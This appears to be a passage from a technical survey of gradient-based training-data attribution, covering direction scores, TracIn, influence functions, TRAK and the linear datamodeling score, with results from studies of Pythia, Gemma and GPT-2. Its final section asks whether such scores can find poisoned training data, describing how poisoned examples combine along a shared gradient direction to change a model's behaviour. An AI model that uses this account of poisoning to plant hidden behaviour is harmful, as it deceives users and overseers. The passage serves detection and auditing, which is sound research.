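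In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average score peaked around step 40,000 of 143,000. Opponents made up at most about 1% of the sampled examples for most of the first 70,000 steps, then rose to about 6% by step 90,000 and to between 8% and 10% near the end. Moving toward the final parameters would therefore have lowered the loss on almost every sequence for most of training, but raised it on nearly one in ten toward the end.

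The researchers sampled 100 examples from each of 26 subject areas in every interval between checkpoints to see which subjects scored highest and lowest. In the first half of training, texts about science and computing were common in the bottom 5% of scores. Later they became less common there and more common in the top 5%, while books and literature became more common at the bottom. Between steps 5,000 and 6,000, for instance, the ten highest-scoring examples included an interview transcript. After step 107,000, the top ten included a technical passage about simulations, and the bottom ten included a scene from a novel.

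Few examples had negative scores early in training, so most of the bottom 5% must have had small positive ones. The science texts that scored low at that stage were therefore probably not pulling the model backward. The score also depends on gradient length, so an example can rank low because the model already predicts it well.

Not all model sizes showed the same shift as the 1.4-billion-parameter model. The lowest-scoring examples changed in a similar way in all the models with 410 million parameters or more, but in the two smallest models, the share of science and computing texts among these examples rose toward the end of training. The highest-scoring examples followed no single trend across all six sizes. The researchers suggest that small models may go through the same phases more slowly. Changing the initial parameters had little effect on the pattern, and changing the order of the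 data had somewhat more.

The rankings also depend on the endpoint. Measuring progress toward step 140,000 instead of step 143,000 hardly changed them, with an average rank correlation of 0.997. The correlation was 0.57 with step 120,000 as the endpoint, −0.17 with step 70,000 and −0.55 with step 30,000. Some of this reversal was inevitable because four of the five intervals in the test came after step 30,000, when moving toward the final model often meant moving away from that checkpoint.

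The shift from literature to science didn't consistently appear when the researchers instead scored examples by their effect on the loss for a particular subject, as TracIn does. The shift describes how the model's parameters moved, and it doesn't show that adding science texts late in pretraining would make a better model. Testing that would require training on different mixtures of data.

### Shared directions in fine-tuning

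In *Gradient Atoms*, Rosser split 5,000 gradients into shared directions. The gradients came from fine-tuning Gemma-3 4B, an open model from Google, on pairs of instructions and responses. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Here, those matrices had 2.2 million parameters in 136 modules.

A few directions of high curvature would dominate any decomposition of these raw gradients. To prevent this, Rosser used EK-FAC to estimate the main directions of curvature and kept 50 per module, which reduced every gradient to 6,800 numbers. Rosser then divided each number by the square root of the curvature along its direction (plus a small constant). Each rescaled gradient supplies one square root of the inverse curvature, so the dot product of two of them contains the full inverse curvature and resembles the product in an influence function.

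Rosser next scaled every gradient to length 1. This keeps a few examples with long gradients from determining the directions, but it also discards information that leverage would use. Finally, a dictionary-learning program looked for 500 directions d₁, …, d₅₀₀, called atoms, such that each rescaled gradient ĝᵢ is approximately a weighted sum of a few of them:

ĝᵢ ≈ Σ aᵢⱼdⱼ, with most of the weights aᵢⱼ equal to zero.

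The program balances the error of this approximation against a penalty on the size of the weights. Unlike singular vectors, the atoms needn't be perpendicular and aren't ordered by importance.

Rosser ranked the 500 atoms by coherence, the average cosine between the original gradients of the 20 examples that used an atom most. Only 5 atoms had a coherence above 0.5, and 43 were above 0.1. The top five corresponded to trivia questions with very short answers (0.73), grammar editing (0.67), yes-or-no questions (0.65), simple arithmetic (0.64) and sorting items into categories (0.61). The whole analysis took about 25 minutes once the curvature estimates were available.

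Rosser concludes that the atoms capture types of task, because examples clustered by how the model responds rather than by subject. But these tasks also have distinctive answer formats. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) separated task from format by rewriting the questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true-or-false, multiple choice and JSON. They measured the average cosine between gradients from different datasets, corrected for noise within each dataset. The cosine was about 0.4 between different benchmarks with the same kind of answer, and about zero between versions of the same benchmark with different kinds of answers. This held in eight models from four families.

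Kim and colleagues didn't test atoms or rescale the gradients by curvature, so their result may not carry over to atoms. It applies more directly to the coherence score, which uses the original gradients. Format probably doesn't fully explain how examples are grouped, since simple arithmetic and short trivia answers ended up in separate atoms. Even so, an auditor who finds a coherent group of examples should check whether they share anything besides answer format.

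### Changing behavior with an atom

To test whether the atoms affect the model's behavior, Rosser also converted five of them back into changes to the LoRA weights and applied each change at five strengths, in both directions. For each atom, a simple text-matching program counted how often the associated behavior appeared in answers to 100 questions. About 60 of the questions invited the behavior and the rest were neutral.

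| Behavior | Coherence | Before | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Code blocks | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

Coherence didn't predict the strength of the effect. The largest increase, from 33% to 94%, came from the atom for bulleted lists, which had one of the two lowest coherence scores. The most coherent atom raised its behavior by only 12 percentage points. An auditor who examined only the most coherent atoms would have missed the one that changed behavior most.

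The increase in bulleted lists is strong evidence that this atom affects formatting, because random damage to the weights would be unlikely to produce it. The decreases are harder to interpret, because a large enough change to the weights can suppress almost any behavior by making the answers worse. Rosser reports that the model became incoherent at high strengths of the yes-or-no atom. A comparison with random directions of the same size would help separate the atoms' specific effects from general damage, but the paper doesn't include one. The small increases for numbered lists and for missing input could be due to chance, especially since each is the best of ten settings.

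Steering shows what a direction does to the model, but attribution also requires showing that particular examples produced that direction. Rosser could have tested this for the bulleted-list atom by removing the 143 examples that used it, fine-tuning again, and checking whether the model still moved along the atom and wrote as many bulleted lists. Without that test, the evidence linking the atoms to their examples is the similarity of their gradients.

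### Outliers that pull in opposite directions

In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) started from the examples and worked toward the direction. They trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole dataset at every step, and recorded the loss on each image. At various steps, they took the images whose loss had just risen or fallen the most and grouped them by eye.

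The groups came in opposing pairs. For example, one group showed planes in front of a blue sky, and the opposing group showed other things in front of a blue sky. A step that strengthens the link between sky and planes lowers the loss on the first group and raises it on the second. Cars and trucks with visible wheels and headlights formed another pair. In text, one pair had passages with a colon before "the" in one group and passages with a colon before a new line in the other.

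Each image's score is the change in its loss over one step, which substitutes for the length of its gradient and takes less compute to measure. To connect the groups with a direction, Rosenfeld and Risteski took 20 images from each group and measured the curvature of each image's loss along the top curvature direction of the whole dataset. Both the curvature and the gradient lengths were much higher than for randomly chosen images.

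These groups may explain why networks bounce between the walls of a valley. With learning rate η, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the valley floor by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the curvature across the valley. The bouncing grows if λ exceeds 2/η. The two-parameter valley described earlier was at this limit. In real networks, the largest curvature often rises to about 2/η and stays near it, a state known as the edge of stability.

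Rosenfeld and Risteski propose that opposing groups cause this. Early in training, the network settles on a compromise between planes and other things with sky behind them. As it amplifies useful features, including the color of the sky, small parameter changes have larger effects on these images. The steps begin to overshoot the compromise, favoring planes on one step and everything else on the next. Because the groups are small, these swings barely affect the overall loss until they become large enough to cause a spike.

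They also analyzed a simple two-layer linear model in which a fraction p of the examples has an extra feature of squared length α/p. The feature's squared length averaged over the dataset is α, however rare the feature is. At the start of training, the top curvature lies between α and 3α, so a tiny group can determine it if the feature is strong enough. They proved that the curvature first falls and later rises, but showed the oscillation that follows only in simulation.

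While two opposing groups are in balance, they have high leverage but almost no net contribution, like the pair (0, 3) and (0, −3) described earlier. Rosenfeld and Risteski also found that at every step, the loss rose on about half of all training images, so the outliers may be extreme cases of something that happens mildly across the whole dataset.

### Later tests of the outlier explanation

In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to tell cars from trucks using 10,000 images. Fifty of these were outliers that they made by shifting ordinary images a long way along the line between the average car and the average truck. By the time training reached the edge of stability, the outliers' combined gradient pointed almost entirely along the top curvature direction.

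The researchers then shifted the same number of images just as far, but each in a different random direction. The group's squared gradient component along the top direction fell about tenfold. To dominate the top direction, the images had to be unusual and their gradients had to have a direction in common.

When the run reached the edge of stability, Kwag and colleagues also copied it and halved the copy's learning rate, which moved the copy away from the edge. The original run made faster progress on the outliers and on a group of mislabeled images, while the copy made faster progress on typical images and those near the class boundary. Under cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, the network soon became confident about the shifted outliers and their gradients shrank. The mislabeled images then had the most effect on the top direction.

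This result confirms that 0.5% of a dataset can dominate the steepest direction, though the shifted outliers pulled in the same direction rather than forming an opposing pair. The effect may be weaker in ordinary data. Among unaltered images, the rank correlation between distance from the class average and alignment with the top direction was 0.39. The difference in progress between groups also shrank as the number of classes grew, so it may be small in language models.

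Opposing gradients seem to be much more widespread in language models. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) studied the point early in training when the loss begins to fall much more slowly. They compared the net change in loss across all tokens with the total size of the individual changes. Increases and decreases in loss canceled about 50% of that total before the slowdown and about 95% after it, which alone cut the improvement by a factor of ten. The individual changes also became smaller, but only by a factor of 1.5.

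The curvature along the updates fell during the slowdown, so Mircea and colleagues reject overshooting in an increasingly steep valley as its cause. This limits how far the account based on image classifiers can explain language model training. They didn't measure the single steepest direction, so a few examples could still dominate it.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, linked opposing groups of tokens to particular directions. They collected top curvature directions from throughout training and split the change in each token's loss among them. The main term of their score multiplies the slope of the token's loss along a direction by the distance the parameters moved along it. They grouped tokens whose losses changed at similar times. The score shows which tokens a movement helped, but it doesn't identify the training examples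 that caused the movement.

In a 9-million-parameter model trained on three-digit addition, this method found a group in which 97% of the tokens required carrying a digit. Grouping tokens by total loss produced no group with more than 51%. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, some groups moved in opposite directions. For example, noun phrases that rename the noun before them moved opposite to similar phrases in lists. Kangaslahti and colleagues kept only directions that lowered the average loss, but movement along a typical one still raised the loss on 47% of the addition tokens and 53% of the Wikipedia tokens.

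### A few examples or many?

Many examples contributed to the path to the final parameters, so deleting the 20 highest-scoring sequences would probably change it very little. For the first half of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia run, almost every sampled sequence had a positive score. Difficulty made only a moderate difference. In the middle of training, the fifth of the texts with the highest perplexity accounted for about 25% of the total score, and the fifth with the lowest for about 15%. These are only rough shares of the movement because the researchers had rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

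Rosser's atoms lie in between, with each of the 50 most coherent ones used by 9 to 227 of the 5,000 examples. These numbers depend partly on the penalty in the dictionary step. Making the penalty ten times smaller raised the typical number of examples per atom from about 100 to about 2,500, and making it ten times larger left no examples. The method alone therefore can't determine how many examples are behind a direction.

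A few examples are most likely to control the steepest direction. This is compatible with Liao and Kyrillidis's finding that the average gradients of whole classes span the top curvature directions in small image classifiers, because a few images with very long gradients can dominate the average for their class. Checking whether they do would require measuring how evenly the images in each class contribute to its average gradient.

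However, projection tests by Song, Ahn and Yun suggest that the steepest direction may matter little for what the model learns. Lasting progress may instead depend on thousands of examples that each contribute a little.

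## How direction scores compare with TracIn and influence functions

TracIn and influence functions begin with an output and a contribution score begins with a direction, but all three combine a training example's gradient with a target vector. Apart from constants that don't affect the ranking, one formula covers them all:

score of example i = gᵢᵀMq.

Here gᵢ is the example's gradient, q is the target vector, and M is a matrix that sets how much each part of the gradient counts. In ordinary attribution, q is the gradient of the loss on a test question, and a positive score means training on the example lowered that loss. To score examples against a direction v, we set q to −v because training moves the parameters against the gradient.

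| Score | Target q | Matrix M | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | test gradient | learning rate × identity | summed over checkpoints |
| Influence function | test gradient | (H + δI)⁻¹ | final model only |
| Contribution | −v | learning rate × identity | summed over steps or checkpoints |
| Ridge leverage | gᵢ itself | (GᵀG + αI)⁻¹ | one checkpoint |

The contribution score is the TracIn score with a direction in place of the test gradient. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought to deep learning in 2017, use the inverse of the curvature matrix where TracIn uses the identity matrix. The small constant δ, called damping, keeps that inverse from becoming extremely large where the loss is nearly flat.

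*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) derives both TracIn and influence functions from the same procedure. You train the finished model a little further, once on all the data and once without example i, and compare the test loss of the two resulting models. If you approximate the loss by its slope alone, the difference is proportional to gᵢ·q, which is TracIn at a single checkpoint, also called Grad-Dot. Adding curvature to the approximation gives the influence function.

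### When the rankings agree

Suppose that v is an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue λ, which means that Hv = λv. Multiplying v by the inverse of H + δI then just divides it by λ + δ, so the influence score is

gᵢᵀ(H + δI)⁻¹(−v) = −gᵢ·v / (λ + δ).

The numerator is the example's contribution at that checkpoint, without the learning rate, and the denominator is the same for every example. Both methods therefore rank the examples identically, as long as λ + δ is positive. An auditor who wants the examples behind the top curvature direction at one checkpoint does not need to compute the inverse Hessian. The same is true for a leading gradient direction when the curvature is estimated from GᵀG, as is common, because that direction is an eigenvector of GᵀG.

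For other directions the rankings can differ. In the valley with curvature 100 along x and 1 along y, suppose example A has the gradient (10, 0) and example B has the gradient (0, 1). Along a direction halfway between the axes, A contributes ten times as much as B, but after division by the curvature it has only a tenth of B's influence. Adding up scores over several checkpoints can also make the rankings differ, because the Hessian's eigenvectors and eigenvalues change during training.

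### What later training does to a push

The inverse curvature accounts for what happens to an example's push after the example has made it. Since each later step multiplies a displacement along a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ, an example that pushes the parameters by η at each of K steps ends up moving them by

η · (1 + (1 − ηλ) + … + (1 − ηλ)ᴷ⁻¹) = (1 − (1 − ηλ)ᴷ) / λ.

The table compares this distance with each method's estimate, for a learning rate of 0.02 and 100 steps.

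| Curvature | Actual distance | TracIn or contribution | Influence function, no damping | Influence function, damping 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 2 | 100 | 1.96 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Along the steepest direction, training quickly reverses most of each push, so contribution overstates the lasting effect by a factor of 20. Along the flattest direction, the pushes persist, so contribution is almost exact. The undamped influence function is 50 times too large there because it assumes training ran to convergence.

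Damping makes the influence function usable in both cases. A damping of 1/(ηK), which is 0.5 here, roughly accounts for the limited length of training. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* uses the same approximation to describe what happens when an iterative method for computing the inverse stops early.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues estimated the effect of removing an example by following it step by step through SGD. They proved that, under suitable conditions, this estimate converges over long training to the influence function plus a component in completely flat directions. Influence functions leave out this component, which depends on the history of the run. In a small regression task the omission hardly mattered, because moving the parameters along a flat direction barely changes the outputs. Late in training, the step-by-step estimates and the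 influence functions had a correlation of about 0.9.

The omission could matter far more when the target is a direction in parameter space, because the loss may be flat along that direction. For example, the loss was no steeper along Olmo-3's net displacement over long stretches of pretraining than along a random direction. Influence functions are least reliable for flat directions, and contribution is most reliable for them.

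Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern in real networks. They took trained models for six datasets (four tabular, one of images and one of movie-review sentences) and trained each model further with one example left out, repeating this for 50 to 100 examples and 100 random orderings of the data. They then measured the cosine similarity between the resulting changes in test loss and each method's scores. Grad-Dot's similarity was usually among the highest at first, but it fell as the extra training continued. The similarity for influence functions that computed the inverse iteratively stayed steady or rose, but never reached Grad-Dot's peak. All the similarities were much lower for images and text than for tables, so the length of training explains only part of the error.

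An auditor who downloads a model without its training checkpoints can measure how sensitive the finished model is to each example, but not how far each example moved the parameters during the original training.

### Following each push to the end

Instead of assuming a fixed curvature, one can track each push through the steps that actually followed it. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, estimate that removing example i from step s changes the final parameters by

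ηₛ · (product of (I − ηₜHₜ) over all later steps t) · gᵢ(θₛ).

This vector is called the example's data value embedding. Its dot product with a test gradient estimates how much deleting the example would change the test loss. Used as a direction score, its dot product with v would estimate how far deleting the example would shift the final parameters along v, rather than only recording the example's push during training.

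The embedding also depends on the order of the data, whereas an influence function gives two copies of an example the same score wherever they appear. When Wang and colleagues estimate the curvature from the gradients, the formula subtracts a term for every later example with a similar gradient. An early document about quantum computing therefore loses influence if many similar documents follow it.

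Their formula assumes SGD. Deng and colleagues compared it with a version for AdamW that tracks a change in the gradient at step s through the optimizer's running averages of past gradients and their squares. To measure the true effect, they removed an example from one training step and reran the rest of training. The table gives each formula's rank correlation with the measured effects for models trained with AdamW.

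| Model | SGD formula, highest learning rate | AdamW formula, highest learning rate | SGD formula, lowest learning rate | AdamW formula, lowest learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, digits | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Deng and colleagues conclude that the optimizer is the most important mismatch between attribution formulas and training. After they corrected it, nearly all the remaining error came from assuming that the parameters change in proportion to an example's weight. This error grew with the learning rate and the number of remaining training steps. For examples that the digit classifiers saw just before the end of training, the AdamW formula ranked the members of each batch almost perfectly at every learning rate.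 But at the highest learning rate, even the corrected formula performed poorly over the whole run.

Deng and colleagues also found a way to estimate each example's error without retraining. In four tests on digits, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true error, so an auditor could use it to decide which scores to distrust.

These experiments didn't test TracIn, which also assumes SGD. TracIn and contribution both ignore later training steps. Using the SGD formula to compute contribution for an AdamW run also gives the wrong value for an example's immediate push on the parameters.

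### TRAK as leverage times a residual

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, brought the classical regression formulas to large networks. Their method replaces the network with a linear model whose inputs are the gradients of the network's output, compresses those gradients by random projection, and applies a formula for leaving out one example. Write φᵢ for the compressed output gradient of training example i, Φ for the matrix with these gradients as its rows, and φ for the compressed output gradient of the test example. The simplified score is

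φᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ · rᵢ.

Everything before rᵢ is the cross-leverage, the off-diagonal counterpart of leverage. It measures how much the test prediction would respond to a change in example i's target. For squared loss, rᵢ is the ordinary residual, and for a classifier it is one minus the probability the model gave the correct answer. TRAK is therefore close to cross-leverage times residual, the same form as influence in regression. The full formula also divides by one minus a weighted leverage, but Park and colleagues found that leaving this out made little difference. They also average the results over several trained models.

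One could score examples against a direction v by replacing φ with a compressed copy of v. The score would then estimate how much each example's target affects the parameters' position along v, multiplied by how far the model is from fitting that target.

Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, analyzed the error from each of the three steps. They compared two extreme cases, a test example that copies a training example and one that is independent of all training examples. Replacing the network with a linear model produced errors as large as the influence itself, so TRAK doesn't reliably preserve the exact order of the examples. The leave-one-out formula added almost no error. Even with the linear approximation, a copy scored far above an unrelated example, which is enough to find the most influential data.

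Random projection can remove this separation between copies and unrelated examples. Tong and colleagues simulated a three-class problem with 200 parameters and divided the 5th-percentile score for copies by the 95th-percentile score for unrelated examples. When this ratio is below 1, some unrelated examples outrank some copies. The ratio was 1.66 for the true influence and 1.49 before projection. It fell to 1.11 with 100 projected dimensions, 0.89 with 50 and 0.42 with 20.

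Leverage helps explain the loss. Because leverages add up to the number of columns, compressing 200 columns to 20 cuts the average leverage to a tenth. A copy's score falls by about the same proportion, while the scores of unrelated examples fall more slowly. Leverages computed from projected gradients are therefore comparable only when they use the same number of dimensions. Contribution doesn't shrink this way because it involves no inverse, although projection still adds noise to its dot products.

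The main theorems of Tong and colleagues apply only to models with fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes most neural networks. An experiment on CIFAR-10 gave qualitatively similar results.

### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues also proposed what has become a standard test of attribution methods, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). It measures how well a method predicts the results of retraining on different parts of the data:

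1. Draw random subsets of the training data, for instance 100 subsets that each contain half of it.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output on a test question. Repeat with several seeds and average.
3. Predict the output for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in it.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, and average it over many test questions.

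A score of 1 means the method ranked the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means its predictions were unrelated to the results. Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 models are usually enough.

Because each subset leaves out half the data, the LDS tests whether many small effects add up correctly, but it is a weak test of whether a method can find groups of near-copies. If fifty documents state the same fact, a random half of the data will almost never exclude all fifty, so nearly all the retrained models will still reproduce the fact. A method could therefore get a high LDS and still fail to find these documents.

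In 2023, Park and colleagues found that influence functions and TracIn predicted the results of retraining much less accurately than TRAK did. On CIFAR-10 and a language task, TRAK matched datamodels with 100 to 1,000 times less computation. Datamodels fit their scores directly to the outputs of thousands of retrained models.

Later work suggests that influence functions performed poorly partly because of bad approximations to the inverse Hessian. EK-FAC makes the inverse practical to compute by simplifying the Hessian's structure, but this biases the result. Iterative methods can approach the exact answer, but may need thousands of steps for each query. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* introduces ASTRA, an iterative method that uses EK-FAC to converge faster and needs only a few hundred steps.

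The researchers tested ASTRA on tables, images and text, using 100 random halves of the data and 100 test questions in each setting. For GPT-2, this meant fine-tuning 1,000 models. Influence functions computed with ASTRA had an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging over several models often raised it to 0.6. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the LDS after averaging was 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. ASTRA also beat TracIn and TRAK in most settings. Vary and colleagues found that even a perfect method would score only about 0.77 on CIFAR-10, so 0.6 is better than it may look.

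One of their experiments is the closest existing evidence on how much attribution depends on a few directions. On two small image classifiers, they restricted the influence function to eigenvectors with eigenvalues above a threshold, which they varied from 0.1 down to 0.00001. Keeping only the directions with the largest eigenvalues substantially lowered the LDS, and adding directions with smaller eigenvalues raised it. So a few directions with large eigenvalues can't replace the full influence function for predicting outputs. Li and colleagues lost little accuracy by keeping the leading gradient directions of GPT-2, but that is consistent with this result because they kept as many as 4,096 per layer.

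### When the gradients hide the evidence

The choice of matrix may matter less for language models than the choice of gradient. Yu and colleagues compared attribution methods on a four-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned on invented facts. In the easier of two tasks, TRAK and EK-FAC were the only gradient-based methods that found many of the right documents. The others, including TracIn, placed less than 35% of them at the top of the ranking. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test questions reduced TRAK's share to almost zero. In the harder task, no gradient-based method exceeded 32%. BM25, a keyword search method, did well throughout because the documents contained distinctive words.

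Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to words that the model had already learned. If the model gives a word probability p, the gradient of the usual loss, −log p, is 1 − p times the gradient of an alternative loss, the negative log-odds −log(p/(1 − p)). At p = 0.99, the usual gradient is a hundredth as long. The words that state a fact can therefore have almost no gradient once the model knows the fact, and averaging over the whole document dilutes their contribution further.

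They tried two remedies, using the log-odds gradient and averaging only the ten highest-scoring words or word pieces in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact, Grad-Dot found 1% of the right documents without either remedy. Using only the top ten pieces raised this to 30%, the log-odds gradient alone to 35%, and both together to 100%.

They also tested the remedies on a separate set of facts by removing the highest-ranked documents, retraining the model with eight seeds, and measuring how much its accuracy fell. A larger drop means that accuracy depended more on the documents the method found. When they removed the most documents, the log-odds gradient increased the drop from 8% to 40% for TRAK. Using both remedies increased it from 7% to 23% for Grad-Dot and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC.

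The factor 1 − p is the residual for the correct word, so the log-odds gradient removes the size of the model's error from the score. This helps in a search for documents that state a fact, but it would make the computed contributions wrong, because the training steps included that factor. A document's gradient is the sum of the gradients for each word, so an auditor could instead split each document's contribution exactly among its words and read the words with the largest contributions. Contributions from early in training should also help, because the model had not yet learned the facts, but TracIn's poor results suggest that early contributions are not enough by themselves.

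### Influence changes during training

All the scores above give each example one number, although the same example can help at one stage of training and harm at another. Lee, Smith and colleagues showed this in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), using a small network that learned the features of animals and plants. The network first learned to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then one mammal from another. Training on "dog" at first helped with "sparrow", because both are animals. It became harmful, and its effect was largest, when the network began to separate mammals from birds.

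Lee and colleagues tracked influence at each checkpoint by sampling parameters near it and measuring how strongly the losses on two examples varied together. They checked these estimates by retraining without "dog" and comparing the losses throughout training. The measured effects changed sign and peaked in a pattern similar to the estimates. When they removed examples only during short periods, the damage was greatest at the predicted peak.

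Influence changed in similar ways in Pythia language models. For instance, learning about opening brackets helped the model learn about closing brackets, and vice versa, very early in training, but soon began to interfere. Influence also changed between patterns that involve induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Their influence on each other began to grow around step 128, peaked around step 30,000 and then declined. In a separate small language model, giving these patterns more weight just as induction began to form sped up its development much more than doing so earlier.

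Wang and colleagues measured how a batch's effect on the final model changes over training. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, influence was high very briefly at the start, low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually toward the end. They also found that choosing better data only in the first 4% of training gave about half the benefit of doing so throughout, while choosing it only in the early and late periods of high influence gave about the same benefit as doing so throughout.

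Lee and colleagues point out that TracIn can add a positive score from one stage of training to a negative score from another and get nearly zero. Contributions to a direction score can cancel in the same way when an example pushes the parameters forward along v and later pushes them back. The total correctly measures the net movement, but it doesn't show that the example mattered at both stages. Since the calculation already produces a contribution for each step or checkpoint, the auditor can report these over time instead of only their sum.

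### The same data, different models

Attribution scores also vary between training runs on the same data. *f-INE* (2025) reports that scores from influence functions, TracIn and TRAK differ greatly when only the order of the data changes. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that attribution should therefore describe how removing an example changes the distribution of models that training could produce.

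An example can affect this distribution without changing its average much. In a simple curve-fitting task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one training point shifted the average prediction most. Removing a neighboring point shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. The LDS averages each subset's output over seeds, so it would largely miss this increase in variation.

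They also question the common conclusion that influence functions fail to predict the effect of deleting a single example. This effect is so small that a low correlation between the predicted and measured values may only reflect measurement noise.

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) cites work by Bae and colleagues showing that influence functions for neural networks can track a "proximal response" even when they don't match retraining. The proximal response is roughly how the model would respond to losing an example if it had to stay close to its current parameters and predictions. The paper also points out that when a model's behavior affects the data it will see next, as in reinforcement learning, removing an example changes the later data as well as the later gradients. None of the formulas above account for this.

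Random seeds cause an extra problem for direction scores because each direction is specific to one run. Swapping two hidden units in a network, along with their connections, leaves every output unchanged but rearranges the parameters. Two networks trained from different starting points could therefore learn the same thing and still move in nearly perpendicular directions. An auditor would then learn almost nothing from measuring one run's movement along the other's v. Fine-tuning runs largely avoid this problem if they all start from the same pretrained model. For models trained from scratch, the auditor would have to match the directions by their effects on outputs.

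### What direction scores add

Direction scores need no query, which remains their clearest advantage. They no longer always have the compute advantage that Rosser pointed to, because with data value embeddings or stored gradients, a new query takes only one dot product per training example. An auditor could combine the approaches by moving the model slightly along v, seeing which answers change most, and using those answers as queries for an influence function.

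Scoring examples by their contribution to a single direction takes about as much compute as TracIn, because both need every example's gradient at several checkpoints. Finding the leading update direction adds little compute. Influence functions use a single checkpoint but need a curvature estimate. Finding the top curvature directions also requires a curvature estimate.

Contribution depends on the optimizer at least as much as TracIn does, because it is meant to divide up the optimizer's actual steps. Influence functions don't use the sequence of steps, but they assume that training has nearly converged. Leverage doesn't depend on the optimizer once the checkpoint is fixed, so it can't show which examples moved the parameters.

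Direction scores are probably less stable than scores for a fixed query. Retraining the model or changing the spacing of the checkpoints can change the direction, and therefore every example's score, but it doesn't change the query.

The largest gap between direction scores and the other methods is in the evidence from deleting training examples. TracIn, influence functions and TRAK have all been tested against hundreds of retrained models, and the results, though mixed, give an auditor some idea of how far to trust each method. No comparable results exist for contribution or leverage along a dominant direction.

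### An experiment that would compare them

No published study appears to test direction scores against TracIn and influence functions on the same retrained models. The LDS design could be used for this test with only small changes.

One could fine-tune GPT-2 on 100 random halves of a dataset, with ten orderings of the data for each half. This gives 1,000 runs, the same number researchers used to test ASTRA on GPT-2. Every run should start from the same pretrained parameters and take the same number of steps, so that distances along a direction are comparable. A reference run on all the data would supply the leading update direction, the leading gradient direction, the net displacement and the top curvature direction. A random direction would serve as a control.

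For each of the 1,000 models, the researchers would record how far the parameters moved along each direction and the loss on a set of test passages. They would then predict the movement using contribution, data value embeddings, damped influence functions and TRAK, each with the direction as its target. They would not need to test TracIn separately here, because TracIn with a direction as its target is the checkpoint version of contribution. For the losses, they would compare the usual versions of TracIn, influence functions and TRAK with scores based on the directions. A simple score of this kind multiplies an example's contribution along each direction by the slope of the test loss along that direction, and sums the results. The same models could test every method, since the random subsets don't depend on the scores.

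Leverage has no sign, so it can't predict which way the parameters will move. Random halves are also a poor test for small groups. A second set of runs could each leave out the 1% of examples that one method ranks highest, or a random 1% for comparison, to test whether the direction is still among the leading ones. Adding a known group of near-copies to the data beforehand would show whether any of the methods can find that group.

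This experiment could also test the calculation for pushes along steep and flat directions. If the calculation is right, contribution should overstate the measured changes most in directions of high curvature, and undamped influence functions should overstate them most in directions of low curvature. The experiment should also include gradient length as a baseline. If removing the examples with the longest gradients changed the movement along v as much as removing the top contributors, calculating the direction would not have improved the search.

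## Can direction scores find poisoned data?

An audit that uses direction scores to find poisoned data depends on four assumptions:

1. The gradients of the poisoned examples have a component in common.
2. This component is large enough to show up among the leading directions.
3. Poisoned examples score higher along that direction than clean ones.
4. Retraining without the highest-scoring examples removes the unwanted behavior.

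Most of the evidence comes from related methods, such as influence scores and scores based on a model's internal representations, so it tests these assumptions only indirectly.

### Do poisoned examples share a direction?

A small set of poisoned examples can change a model's behavior only if their effects on the parameters add up. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) expresses this with a first-order approximation. Let J measure how strongly the model shows the behavior the attacker wants, and let ḡ be the average gradient of the poisoned examples. A small training step on those examples changes J in proportion to −∇J·ḡ. If their gradients canceled out, ḡ would be close to zero and the attack would fail.

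But the individual gradients needn't look alike. If a thousand gradients each have length 1 and every pair has a cosine of only 0.1, their average has length 0.32, ten times what it would be if they were unrelated. An attack can therefore have a strong combined effect on the parameters even when the gradients of any two of its examples are only weakly similar.

The similarity has two sources. Since an example's gradient in a linear layer is the product of the error signal eᵢ and the layer's input hᵢ, the dot product of two gradients is

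gᵢ·gₘ = (eᵢ·eₘ)(hᵢ·hₘ).

Examples that teach the same response tend to have similar error signals, but their gradients are still nearly perpendicular if the network represents the examples very differently.

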